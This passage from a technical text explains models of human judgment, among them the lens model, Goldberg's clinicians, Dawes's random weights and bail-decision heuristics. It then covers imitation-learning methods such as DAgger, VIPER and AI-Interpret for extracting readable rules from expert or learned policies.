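Even then, a large weight does not always mean that the judge relied on the cue. In one of Hoffman's examples, the first cue correlates 0.40 with the judgments and the second correlates 0, but the two cues correlate 0.71 with each other. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear relationship, and 0 is no linear relationship.) With all variables on a common scale, regression gives the first cue a weight of 0.80 and the second a weight of −0.57. The second cue would get this weight even if the judge had never seen it. Hoffman therefore multiplied each weight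 by the cue's own correlation with the judgments and divided by the squared correlation between the equation's predictions and the judgments. This gives the first cue a relative weight of 1 and the second 0.

### The same cues predict the judgment and the truth

The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, adds a second equation. One regression predicts the judge's ratings from the cues, and the other predicts the truth from the same cues. The judge's accuracy then splits exactly into two parts:

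rₐ = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the truth.
- Rₑ shows how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the truth.
- Rₛ shows how well a weighted sum of the cues can predict the judge.
- G is the correlation between the predictions of the two equations.
- C is the correlation between what the two equations miss.

The first part is the accuracy that comes from weighing the cues sensibly. The second is the judge's remaining accuracy, for example from recognising an informative combination of symptoms.

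Now suppose the judge's equation makes the decisions instead of the judge. It follows its own weights perfectly, so Rₛ becomes 1, and it has no knowledge beyond those weights, so the second part disappears. Its correlation with the truth is G · Rₑ. The difference between the model and the judge is

Δ = G · Rₑ · (1 − Rₛ) − C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²)

A weighted-sum model of a judge's decisions gains accuracy by removing lapses due to boredom, tiredness or distraction, but loses accuracy by leaving out any valid knowledge that a weighted sum cannot express. Which effect is larger depends on the judge and the task.

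### Twenty-nine clinicians and their models

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this on the difficult task of telling psychotic patients (out of touch with reality) from neurotic ones (disturbed but still in touch with it). He used 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, all diagnosed as one or the other. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists saw only each patient's scores on 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated the patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Goldberg fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings, without using the true diagnoses, and then compared the clinicians' ratings and the equations' predictions with those diagnoses.

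The models generally predicted the diagnosis slightly better than the clinicians did, even though the task seemed to favour the clinicians. According to conventional wisdom about the test, the pattern of scores separated the two groups, and a weighted sum should handle such patterns badly. The typical clinician's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnosis, compared with 0.31 for the typical model. The clinicians ranged from 0.14 to 0.39 and the models from 0.16 to 0.43. In 25 of the 29 pairs the model did better than its own clinician, and in the other four it trailed by at most 0.01.

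The result mostly held for new patients. When Goldberg built the models on half the patients and tested them on the other half, the models came out ahead in 86% of the comparisons. When he built them on only 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, they still came out ahead in 72%.

The lens model shows where the small gain came from. The last two columns of this table are approximate because they are calculated from Goldberg's averages.

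| Judge | Judge's correlation with the truth | Model's correlation | Gain from consistency | Valid knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical clinician, all patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Typical clinician, one group of 181 patients | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians, all patients | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

In the group of 181 patients, the clinicians' weights were poor (G was 0.24), so applying them consistently gained little, while the clinicians' other knowledge helped more than usual. Averaging 29 clinicians' opinions (last row) also removes inconsistency, because most individual lapses cancel out, and this leaves little for a model to improve. The average opinion also beats the typical model, but it requires 29 clinicians to read every file.

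Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, later identified some of the knowledge missing from the equations. Clinicians considered how widely a patient's scores were scattered. Two patients may have the same average on the psychotic scales, but one has moderate scores throughout while the other has one very high score and one low one. The second patient is more likely to be psychotic, because one strong psychotic symptom was enough for the diagnosis. Clinicians who relied more on scatter tended to have more of the accuracy that a weighted sum misses. Adding scatter to the best known formula for the diagnosis raised its correlation with the truth slightly, from 0.44 to 0.46 in one set of patients and from 0.41 to 0.45 in another.

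Models of judges are usually more accurate than the judges themselves in other fields too, though not by much. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from predicting bankruptcies to forecasting hail. The average gain in correlation was 0.07. It was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts, which was not distinguishable from zero. They count the model as more accurate in 42 tasks, but their figures for the separate tasks show 35 gains, 11 losses, and six differences that round to zero. Clinicians who estimated IQ from inkblot tests beat their models by 0.14 and 0.17. In four weather-forecasting tasks, the forecasters and their models were equally accurate.

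### Weights chosen at random

Dawes argued in 1971 that these models work because they extract a judge's sound principles from erratic behaviour. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes (1972) withdrew this explanation, writing "I was wrong." An assistant had built 10,000 equations with random weights for each of several prediction tasks. Only the direction of each cue was fixed in advance, so that higher test scores, for example, always counted in an applicant's favour.

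The table gives the average correlations with the truth that Dawes reported in 1979. The last column shows the results of weighting all cues equally after putting them on a common scale.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
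| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights beat the judges' own weights in three of the five rows, and equal weights beat them in all five. The judges knew which way each cue pointed, but there is little sign here that they knew how much weight to give it.

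The reason is that very different weights can produce similar scores. Take two uncorrelated cues, X and Y, on a common scale. One judge counts X double and another counts Y double. The correlation between 2X + Y and X + 2Y is

(2 + 2) / (√5 · √5) = 0.80

If X and Y have a correlation of 0.5, as test scores and grades might, the correlation between the two judges' scores rises to 0.93. The judges disagree about which cue matters more, but they would rank most applicants in much the same order. Weights matter more when the cues are negatively correlated. If the correlation between X and Y is −0.5, the judges' scores have a correlation of only 0.50.

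A policy-capturing study's finding that a manager gives experience twice the weight of education may mean very little. Quite different weights could fit the same decisions almost as well, and a new sample of cases could reverse which factor gets more weight. Dawes concluded in 1972 that linear equations are useful for prediction but "lousy models of human judgment", because they can fit almost any data.

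The expert's contribution is knowing what to look for. Dawes describes a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and rated the overall severity. An equation using the recorded features predicted how long the patients lived, but the doctors' overall ratings did not.

Whether a model predicts better than the person it imitates can also depend on how the researcher codes the cues. In a study by Robert Libby, 43 loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers judged 74% of the firms correctly, and models of their judgments 72%. Libby concluded that the officers were more accurate than their models. Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling the ratios, some of which had a few extreme values, and found that 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they imitated.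 The ratio of assets to liabilities, used alone, was right for 80% of the firms.

### Trees that stop at the first decisive cue

A weighted sum uses every cue and lets a strong point offset a weak one. Some psychologists doubt that busy people decide this way, and propose fast-and-frugal trees instead, in which at least one answer to every question leads straight to a decision. The admission tree in the emergency department example is a fast-and-frugal tree. If the patient's oxygen is low, the doctor decides without asking about age.

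Dhami (2003), in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, compared the two ideas using bail decisions in two London courts. Her simple model was the matching heuristic. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, explain how a researcher builds it:

1. For each cue, pick the value that points towards a harsh decision.
2. Rank the cues by the share of cases with that value that ended harshly.
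3. Go down the first k cues. If any of them has its harsh value, predict a harsh decision and stop. Otherwise, predict a lenient one.
4. Choose the k that gives the most correct predictions on the cases used to build the model.

In both courts, the matching heuristic predicted decisions better than a weighted sum of the cues. Dhami found that the courts relied on earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and the previous bench, and called this "passing the buck". Those earlier decisions had no significant relationship to the characteristics of the case. *Simply criminal*, a study of how burglars judge whether a house is occupied, also found that the matching heuristic predicted better than a weighted sum. The burglars' most important cue was a vehicle outside.

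The psychologist Arndt Bröder objected that the comparison was unfair, because the number of cues in the heuristic could vary while the weighted sum had to use them all. Leiser and Schatzberg raised another problem with the first step. Suppose 300 of 400 men received harsh sentences, as did 90 of 100 women. More men than women received harsh sentences, so Dhami's version would treat "male" as the value that predicts a harsh sentence, even though women were more likely to receive one.

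The researchers tested both models on 639 cases from two Israeli traffic judges, giving each model its best settings. The difference in fit was no longer significant, although the heuristic used fewer than two cues on average and the weighted sum used six to nine. Neither model did well. The heuristic matched only about 60% of decisions on new cases, when guessing would match 50%. The researchers also could not find out how the judges traded off fines, licence suspensions and prison terms, so they had to invent their own severity scale by adding these up.

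Looking for combinations of cues revealed more about one of the judges. This judge harshly punished 89% of Arab defendants who failed to appear in court, compared with 45% to 49% of Arab defendants who appeared and of Jewish defendants whether or not they appeared. A weighted sum with one weight for ethnicity and one for absence would have blurred this pattern.

A more basic problem with treating the contest as evidence about how judges think is that the matching heuristic makes the same predictions as a suitable points table. The heuristic predicts a harsh decision if any of its k cues has the harsh value. So does a table that gives one point for each of those cues with the harsh value and sets the threshold at one point. Every fast-and-frugal tree has an equivalent points table, as the admission tree did. The heuristic therefore cannot fit decisions better than the best weighted sum, and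 in the contest it beat only one method of setting the weights and threshold. Once the k cues are chosen, the order of the questions does not affect the heuristic's predictions, so court records cannot show which cue a magistrate looked at first.

They also cannot easily show that the magistrates were copying the prosecution. If both respond to something the researcher did not record, such as the defendant's manner in court, their decisions will agree even if neither pays attention to the other.

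### The ceiling set by an inconsistent teacher

Suppose a doctor decides 100 cases in March and the same 100 cases in June, without being told they are repeats. She makes the same decision on 82 and changes her mind on 18. A fixed rule matches her exactly once on each of those 18, so no such rule can match more than 182 of her 200 decisions, or 91%.

The ceiling for her future decisions is lower, because some of the 82 agreements were luck. How much lower depends on where she is inconsistent. Here are two doctors who would both be expected to repeat 82% of their decisions:

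| Doctor | Chance of repeating a decision | Best possible fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Makes her usual decision 90% of the time on every case | 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% | 90% |
| Is certain about 64 cases and tosses a coin for the other 36 | 64% + half of 36% = 82% | 64% + half of 36% = 82% |

If a judge gives the same answer both times in a share a of yes-or-no cases, and the two rounds are independent, the ceiling on a rule's fidelity lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2. For the second doctor, a rule with a fidelity of 80% would be almost as good as a rule can get, though it may look mediocre. Without repeated cases, the researcher can't tell whether a better rule could match the missing 20% of decisions or whether no rule could. Judges who remember their first answers will seem more consistent than they are.

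For ratings, the ceiling on the correlation is the square root of the judge's reliability, which is the correlation between the two rounds. The ceilings for Hoffman's two judges of intelligence were 0.94 and 0.91. The first judge's equation had a correlation of 0.95 with the ratings, which matches the ceiling within sampling error. The second judge's equation reached only 0.83. Dividing 0.83 by the ceiling gives 0.91, which leaves unexplained about 18% of the consistent variation in this judge's ratings that a better rule might explain. The lens model's Rₛ falls both when a judge is erratic and when a judge consistently follows a rule that isn't a weighted sum, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

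Real court records seldom contain exact repeats of a case, so Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) matched similar cases instead in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, a study of about 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. The same magistrate treated similar cases alike 76% of the time, compared with about 55% for different magistrates.

They also fitted a small decision tree to each magistrate, using the GOSDT program. For 17 of the 21, the tree matched at least 85% of the decisions. But they had first removed the cases that none of the near-optimal trees for that magistrate could predict, about 18% of all cases. This makes the fit look much better. For one magistrate, the best tree matched 66% of decisions before the removal, and the final tree matched 92% afterwards.

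Manchanda and colleagues defend the removal by reporting that they read 100 of the removed cases and found that every one involved a form error, a record from another county, or a detail missing from the database. Form errors are noise, but the missing details often are not. In one pair of family assault cases, the magistrate released only one defendant on a personal bond because the other's assault was more violent. A rule that ignores the violence of an assault misses part of how the magistrate decides, and its fidelity score should be lower as a result.

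### Predicting a judgment without describing the thinking

Hoffman also compared his paramorphic models, which need not describe how a judge thinks, with one judge's own account. A psychologist who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores said that he looked for overall patterns, considered some scores in pairs, and mostly ignored values near the average. Hoffman turned this account into an equation with products of scores and extra emphasis on extreme values. The equation had a correlation of 0.88 with the psychologist's ratings, while a plain weighted sum of the eight scores had a correlation of 0.91.

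A good linear fit is weak evidence that the psychologist was wrong about his own thinking, although Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are. In the ellipse experiment in Dawes's table, the experimenters calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness together in pairs and adding the three products. No cue added to the value on its own, yet an equally weighted sum of the three cues had a correlation of 0.97 with the true values. A weighted sum can therefore also closely match the judgments of a psychologist who really does look for patterns.

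Researchers can learn more about how a person reaches a judgment by designing cases where the rival accounts predict different answers. They can also record which facts the person looks up and in what order, as some studies of multi-step planning do.

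## Copying a policy that acts step by step

Driving, playing a game and planning a trip all involve a policy, which maps situations to actions, and each action helps determine the next situation. For example, a driver who steers too far to the left is then closer to the edge of the road, whereas a clinician who misjudges one patient does not change the next patient's symptoms. A demonstration is a recorded pair of a situation and the action the teacher took in it. A policy's return is the total reward it collects over the whole sequence.

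### How small errors compound

The simplest way to copy a policy is to treat the demonstrations as separate cases and fit a rule to them, using the methods already described. The data cover only situations that the teacher reached. When the rule acts on its own, its first mistake may lead to a situation the teacher never reached. The data don't show what to do there, so a second mistake becomes more likely.

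Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how bad this can get:

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the teacher + T²ε

Here T is the number of steps, each step has a loss between 0 and 1, and ε is the share of situations the teacher encounters in which the copy disagrees with the teacher. The chance that the copy makes a first mistake is at most Tε, and that mistake can add at most T to the total loss, so the expected extra loss is at most T²ε. In some tasks, the extra loss does grow with the square of T.

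Suppose a copy agrees with its teacher in 99% of the situations the teacher encounters. The table compares a task in which the copy recovers immediately from each mistake with one in which it never recovers from its first mistake.

| Steps in the task | Expected wrong steps, immediate recovery | Expected wrong steps, no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 |
| 500 | 5 | 402 |

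Ross and colleagues saw the problem in two video games. In a kart-racing game, a human expert steered around a track that floats in space, and they fitted a simple controller to the images and the steering. Adding more of the expert's laps did not reduce the number of falls. The laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The policy trained to copy it often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the program never got into.

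### Asking the teacher about the copy's situations

The remedy proposed by Ross and colleagues is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. Let the teacher act, and fit a first copy to the demonstrations.
2. Let the copy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what to do in each of these situations, and add the answers to all the earlier demonstrations.
4. Fit a new copy to the whole collection, and return to step 2.
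5. After a set number of rounds, keep the copy that performs best in validation.

TREPAN and similar methods also query the teacher about new cases, but they generate those cases from a statistical model of the inputs. DAgger takes them from the copy's own behaviour, so the teacher's answers cover the situations the copy gets into. In the kart game, with one lap of training per round, the copy no longer fell off the track after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., it learned to get unstuck.

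DAgger improves the guarantee as well. With enough rounds, at least one of the copies satisfies

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the teacher + uTε + a constant

Now ε is the lowest disagreement that any single rule in the family could achieve over the situations collected in all the rounds. The new term u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. In the proof, the teacher at first acts at every step, and the copy then takes over one step at a time. Each handover adds at most u times the chance of a disagreement at that step, so T handovers add at most uTε.

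If the teacher can steer back to the middle of the track within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. If a single wrong action can lose the game, u may be as large as T, and the limit returns to T²ε.

DAgger is harder to use for readable rules copied from people for two reasons. Its guarantee relies on a smooth, convex (bowl-shaped) measure of error, which decision trees do not have. It also needs a teacher who can say what to do in situations the learner got into. A program can do this without tiring, but a human expert may, for example, have to give steering commands for a kart that does not respond to them.

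### Weighting situations by the cost of a mistake

Disagreement counts every mistake equally, although some matter far more than others. For example, a delivery robot might make 100 decisions, 95 on open pavement and five at road crossings. The penalty for a wrong action is 0.1 on the pavement and 50 at a crossing.

| Rule | Wrong on the pavement | Wrong at crossings | Fidelity | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
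| A | 0 | 5 | 95% | 250 |
| B | 40 | 0 | 60% | 4 |

A search for the lowest disagreement would choose rule A. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) proves that, in tasks of any length, the policy that disagrees less with the teacher can collect a much lower return. In the paper's example, the teacher collects a return of T. One candidate policy disagrees with the teacher in a share of situations that shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer, yet its return is zero. The other disagrees in a large share of situations but collects nearly all of the teacher's return.

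Their algorithm, VIPER, copies teachers trained by reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards by trial and error. Such a teacher often comes with estimates of how good each action is. Let Q(s, a) be the return the teacher expects if it takes action a in situation s and then continues as usual, and let V(s) be the return it expects if it chooses the action itself. VIPER gives each situation the weight

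w(s) = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) of any action

VIPER weights each demonstration by how much reward the worst possible action would lose in that state. It runs the same loop as DAgger, but before fitting each tree it redraws the demonstrations with probabilities proportional to their weights. In the robot example, it would draw each crossing 500 times as often as each stretch of pavement. An ordinary program such as CART can then grow the tree without modification.

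The resulting trees were about a tenth the size of DAgger's. They played Pong perfectly when given the positions of the ball and paddles instead of the raw image, and they balanced a pole on a moving cart without a failure. The main aim was to prove properties of the policy. For a simplified version of Pong, Bastani and colleagues used a logic solver to check whether the tree could ever lose. The solver found a starting position from which it lost, and making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem. The trees counted as small if they had fewer than 1,000 nodes, so they may still be hard to read.

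*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that if no tree approximates the teacher well, the extracted tree performs badly, even though a good tree that behaves differently may exist.

The weight also depends on the worst available action, whichever action the tree chose. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on the left or the right, but would crash if it went straight on. If the teacher goes right, VIPER penalises a tree for going left as heavily as for crashing. In *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues treat actions to which the teacher gives nearly equal probability as equally correct, so their program can pick whichever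 leads to fewer rules. A plain fidelity score would count many of these choices as errors.

### Formulas that say which actions are allowed

Trees like VIPER's map a situation to an action. This works badly when the available actions change from one situation to the next, as they do in a board game. *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2019) instead uses predicates about a situation and an action together, such as "the cell to the right of this move is empty". It combines them into a formula, an "or" of "ands", that determines whether an action is allowed. The policy picks at random among the allowed actions, or among all actions if the formula allows none.

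To learn the formula, the method treats each of the teacher's actions as a positive example and every other action available in that situation as a negative one. It adds predicates in order of simplicity, fits decision trees to the examples, reads a formula off each tree, and scores the formula by

log score = sum of log π(a | s) over the demonstrations + sum of log p(f) over the predicates used

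Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes the teacher's action, and p(f) is the probability that a fixed random procedure for writing predicates would produce f. Complicated predicates have a low p(f), so the second sum acts as a penalty on size, like the λ · size(g) term in the general problem. The method is Bayesian because its score combines this prior preference for simple formulas with the fit to the data. The method keeps the 25 best formulas and chooses each action by their vote.

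The policies learned from five or fewer demonstrated games won every new test instance of six grid games. Neural networks trained on the same demonstrations failed to generalise.

Under the first sum, however, one odd demonstration can eliminate an otherwise excellent rule unless the model allows for noise. With ten demonstrations and twelve possible actions in each, a formula that allows every action gives the teacher's actions a combined probability of (1/12)¹⁰, which is tiny but positive. A formula that picks out exactly the right action nine times but forbids the teacher's action once gives them a probability of zero.

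### A planning task with hidden rewards

In *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies*, Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021) set out to turn machine-made policies into flowcharts that people could follow, then tested the flowcharts on volunteers. Their algorithm, AI-Interpret, builds on the method for learning logical formulas and makes it less fragile.

They used a planning task called Mouselab-MDP, which a person or a program can perform. A monkey at the bottom of a tree can climb along one of six paths. The first step leads to one of three nodes, each of which leads to one more node, which then branches into two end nodes. Each of the 12 nodes hides a reward or a loss. Revealing one costs $1, and the player can reveal as many as they like before choosing a path. The score is the total along the path minus the fees.

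The policy in question decides which node to reveal next and when to stop. A situation is therefore what the player knows so far, and an action is a click or the decision to stop. The three versions of the task differ in where the large amounts are:

| Version | First level | Second level | End nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | ±2 or ±4 | ±4 or ±8 | ±24 or ±48 |
| Decreasing | ±24 or ±48 | ±4 or ±8 | ±2 or ±4 |
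| Constant | ±5 or ±10 | ±5 or ±10 | ±5 or ±10 |

All four values at a node are equally likely, so choosing a path blindly has an expected score of zero. Each node is either hidden or shows one of four values, so there are 5¹² (about 244 million) possible states of knowledge. The researchers computed the best policy for each version using dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of a task. These optimal policies are the teachers, but they amount to tables too large for anyone to read.

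### How AI-Interpret searches

AI-Interpret looks for the formula f that

maximises the number of demonstrations that f imitates

subject to: no "and" in f joins more than d predicates, and return of f / return of the teacher ≥ α

The limit on d keeps the rule readable. The limit on the return excludes rules that match many of the teacher's actions but fail where it counts. Skirzyński and colleagues set d at 5 and α at 0.7. For each version of the task they recorded 64 complete runs of the teacher, each of which contains several demonstrations. The search goes as follows:

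1. Turn each demonstration into a string of 14,206 zeros and ones, one for each predicate.
2. Group similar strings into clusters (18 for the increasing and constant versions, 23 for the decreasing one), and ignore any cluster with less than 2.5% of the demonstrations.
3. Give each cluster a value: how well the formula-learning method can describe that cluster on its own, multiplied by the cluster's share of all demonstrations.
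4. Fit formulas to all the remaining clusters together, first with single predicates, then with "ands" of up to two, and so on up to five.
5. Run each formula 100,000 times to estimate its return. Among those whose share of the teacher's return is within 0.025 of the best, choose the one with the fewest predicates.
6. If this formula earns at least 70% of the teacher's return, stop. Otherwise, drop the cluster with the lowest value and go back to step 4.

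If the clusters run out, the algorithm reports that it found no rule. The procedure only approximates the stated goal, because it stops at the first acceptable formula and never brings back a cluster it has dropped.

AI-Interpret also handles compounding errors differently from DAgger. It runs the rule and rejects it if the mistakes lower performance too much. It does not query the teacher about situations that only the rule reaches, although this teacher could easily provide actions for them.

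These are the rules it found, in plain words:

| Version | Rule | Rule's return | Teacher's return | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | Reveal end nodes until one shows 48, then stop. | 39.17 | 39.97 | 98% |
| Decreasing | Reveal all three first-level nodes, then stop. | 28.47 | 30.14 | 94% |
| Constant | Reveal first- and second-level nodes on the most promising path until one shows 10, then reveal the two end nodes above it. Stop if the best path goes through the 10; otherwise continue. | 7.03 | 9.33 | 75% |

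Skirzyński and colleagues describe all three rules as performing almost as well as the teacher. This is fair for the first two, but the third earns a quarter less return than the teacher and passes only because the threshold is 70%.

The decreasing version is simple enough to check by hand. The best of three first-level nodes is worth 31.5 on average, and revealing all three subtracts 3, so the rule should earn 28.5, which agrees with the simulation. The rule also wastes clicks. A player who finds 48 on the first click cannot find a better first-level node, but the rule still reveals the other two. Stopping at the first 48 would reduce the average number of clicks from 3 to about 2.3 and raise the return to 29.2. Adding this condition would close about two-fifths of the gap between the rule and the teacher, but AI-Interpret did not search for it because the shorter rule had already passed.

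The return threshold needs care in other tasks because a ratio depends on where the scale's zero is. Adding 100 points to every score in the constant version would raise the rule's share from 75% to 98% without changing any clicks. If all returns are negative, as in a task that deducts one point per step, a worse rule gets a higher ratio. An analyst could instead measure the share of the teacher's advantage over a simple baseline that the rule keeps. In the planning task, the baseline is a blind choice with an expected score of zero, so the two measures agree.

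### What the rule leaves out

Dropping clusters makes the search much more likely to succeed. Skirzyński and colleagues ran 120 tests on the three versions and a fourth with different rewards, using 8, 64 or 128 runs of the teacher. AI-Interpret found a rule in every test. The original formula-learning method, which has to explain all the demonstrations, succeeded in 26 tests, and a variant that dropped demonstrations at random succeeded in 40. Counting failures as zero, AI-Interpret averaged 87% of the teacher's return, compared with 20% for the original method and 31% for the random variant.

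The drawback is that AI-Interpret used only some of the teacher's demonstrations to find its final rule, 59% on average. The share was 84% in the increasing version, 53% in the decreasing version and 52% in the constant version.

These shares do not measure fidelity, because a finished rule may also match some of the dropped demonstrations, and it may match the teacher only weakly, for example by allowing five clicks where the teacher made one. The published measures of each rule cover its return, its size, the share of demonstrations used and the reliability of the search. They omit the share of all the teacher's actions that the rule reproduces, even though the algorithm is supposed to maximise it.

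The return figures, such as the simple rule earning 94% of what the teacher earns, are sound despite the missing demonstrations, because they come from fresh runs in which the rule had to handle every situation that arose. A person who wants good advice about the monkey's tree can rely on them. The claim that the rule describes the teacher is much weaker, particularly in the two versions where nearly half the demonstrations are missing. For example, the statement that the teacher reveals all three first-level nodes and then stops may be false in many runs.

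Auditors should be especially wary because the algorithm drops the rarer of two clusters first when they are equally hard to describe, since a cluster's value includes its share of the demonstrations. If a lending policy treated one small group of applicants strangely, those cases would be among the first dropped. The study of Texas magistrates had a similar problem when its researchers removed the bail decisions that their trees could not predict. Human-Interpret, a later adaptation of the algorithm to people's recorded clicks, has the same problem.

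### A vocabulary made by hand

Researchers also decided what the rules could describe. They wrote 41 basic building blocks, which a grammar combined into the 14,206 predicates. Some capture simple facts, such as whether a node is still hidden. Others build in a good deal of knowledge about the task, such as whether a node lies on the best path found so far. The researchers then translated the chosen predicates into questions by hand, for example "Was the previously observed value a 48?", and revised the wording after testing it with volunteers.

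If the vocabulary lacks a concept that the teacher's behaviour depends on, AI-Interpret may still return a short rule with a good return. The only sign of the problem is that it had to drop many demonstrations. Skirzyński and colleagues consider this an advantage because the analyst doesn't have to keep adjusting the predicates. But it also makes it hard to tell whether the dropped behaviour was unimportant or the vocabulary couldn't describe it.

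A bigger vocabulary also makes it more likely that some rule will match the demonstrations by luck. With 14,206 predicates, there are about 1.5 × 10²⁰ ways to join five predicates or their negations with "and". By the limit on luck given earlier, even with 500 independent demonstrations, the best-matching rule's true rate of disagreement could differ from its measured rate by about 22 percentage points. The preference for simple predicates helps, and a computed teacher can easily supply more demonstrations. But an analyst with a few dozen recordings of a human expert has no teacher to query and, in most cases, no simulator in which to test the rule's return.

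### Turning text explanations into rules

*Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) starts from explanations in plain language. A user asks a trained policy a question such as "When will you tilt the antenna up?" A language model translates the question into a database query, and an ordinary program summarises the matching records. The program divides each measurement into levels such as "low" and "high", clusters the records, and reports the conditions that the frequent records in each cluster share. The answer reads like "when interference is below medium and throughput is low".

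To check such explanations, the researchers turn them into rules and use the rules to choose actions. Each condition votes for an action, with a weight equal to the share of matching records in which the policy took that action. If no condition fits, the program uses the nearest one.

In the pole-balancing task, the rules agreed with the policy on about 73% of recorded situations but reached only about 17% of the highest return. Terra and colleagues point out that a few mistakes in critical situations can decide the outcome, and that their rules came only from recorded data. VIPER's trees got a perfect score on a version of the same task. They were probably much larger, but VIPER also made extra queries to the policy in situations that the copy reached and gave extra weight to the situations that mattered. In another standard task, driving an underpowered car up a hill, the best rules agreed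 with the policy more than 90% of the time and got the car to the top in some runs.

The researchers also ran a test in a simulated mobile network, where the policy adjusts the tilt of antennas on seven base stations. The trained policy's return was 11.08.

| Rules for the antennas | Agreement with the policy | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels per measurement | 70% | 10.88 |
| Six levels per measurement | 79% | 9.94 |
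| Six levels, adjusted to increase agreement | 80% | 10.10 |

The rules that agreed least with the policy performed best. The differences may partly be noise, since these simulations took a lot of computation to run, but the table gives no evidence that a few more points of agreement improve the return.

### Growing a tree from contradictions

In *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, 2026), the teacher is a language model, GPT-6 Luna, and the copy learns while a simulated warehouse robot works. The robot's own controller follows a route but can freeze when something blocks the way. Every two seconds, a supervisor decides whether to continue, plan a new route, wait, turn, resume the old route or call a human.

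The program checks a decision tree first and calls the language model only when the tree has no trusted rule for the situation. A rule becomes trusted once the model has confirmed it in two separate runs. A new rule starts general, using only the first three of 13 features. If the model later gives a different answer in a situation the rule covers, the program splits the rule at the first feature that differs between the earlier situation and the new one.

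As in DAgger, the teacher labels situations that arise while the copy is acting, but the program skips situations that a trusted rule already covers, so the teacher would never correct that rule's mistakes. To find these mistakes, the program replays each run in the simulator without one of the supervisor's interventions. If the robot does just as well or better, the intervention was unnecessary or harmful. The program stops using a rule that has ten such results and at most one intervention that proved necessary.

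The tree had learned from the language model to wait whenever a pedestrian was ahead. The rule looked successful because the pedestrian usually walked on and the robot then moved again. Replays showed that waiting was generally unnecessary, and the program removed the rule after six runs.

After 200 practice layouts, Ceder and colleagues froze the trees and tested them without the language model on 20 new layouts in which the controller alone always failed. The trees handled 18.3 correctly on average over three repetitions, compared with 16.3 for the language model and 18 for a set of handwritten rules. During practice, questions to the language model fell from 1.8 to 0.1 per run.

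The tree outscored the language model it was copied from, but better judgment may not be the only reason. The language model's answers took effect about eight control cycles after the robot's report, while the tree's took effect after one. The retired rules cannot explain most of the gap, because trees grown without any replays also scored 18 on these layouts. Replay helped more on another 100 layouts, where the trees averaged 94.7 correct with it and about 92 without it.

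The researchers had chosen the 13 features and taken nearly all of their thresholds from the tests in the handwritten rules, so the tree only had to learn which combinations called for which action. Retired rules could also return. On three layouts that the robot drove repeatedly, the program retired the rule about waiting for pedestrians in eight of nine trials, but the language model tended to give its old answer when asked again, and the tree relearned the rule in two trials.

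## Describing how people plan and choose over several steps

AI-Interpret learned from a single computed policy that made no mistakes and that the researchers could run as often as they liked. Learning from a group of people is harder because they follow different policies, make mistakes, and can provide only a limited number of choices.

People solve the same task in different ways. Suppose that in the version of the monkey task with the largest amounts at the end nodes, half the players reveal end nodes until they find a 48, clicking 3.3 times on average, and the other half pick a path without revealing anything. A single rule for everyone would have to describe a player who clicks about 1.6 times, which matches neither group. People also change strategy as they learn, and sometimes misclick. DAgger can ask its teacher about new situations, but the analyst can't ask the participants after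 the experiment is over.

### From clicks to an English instruction

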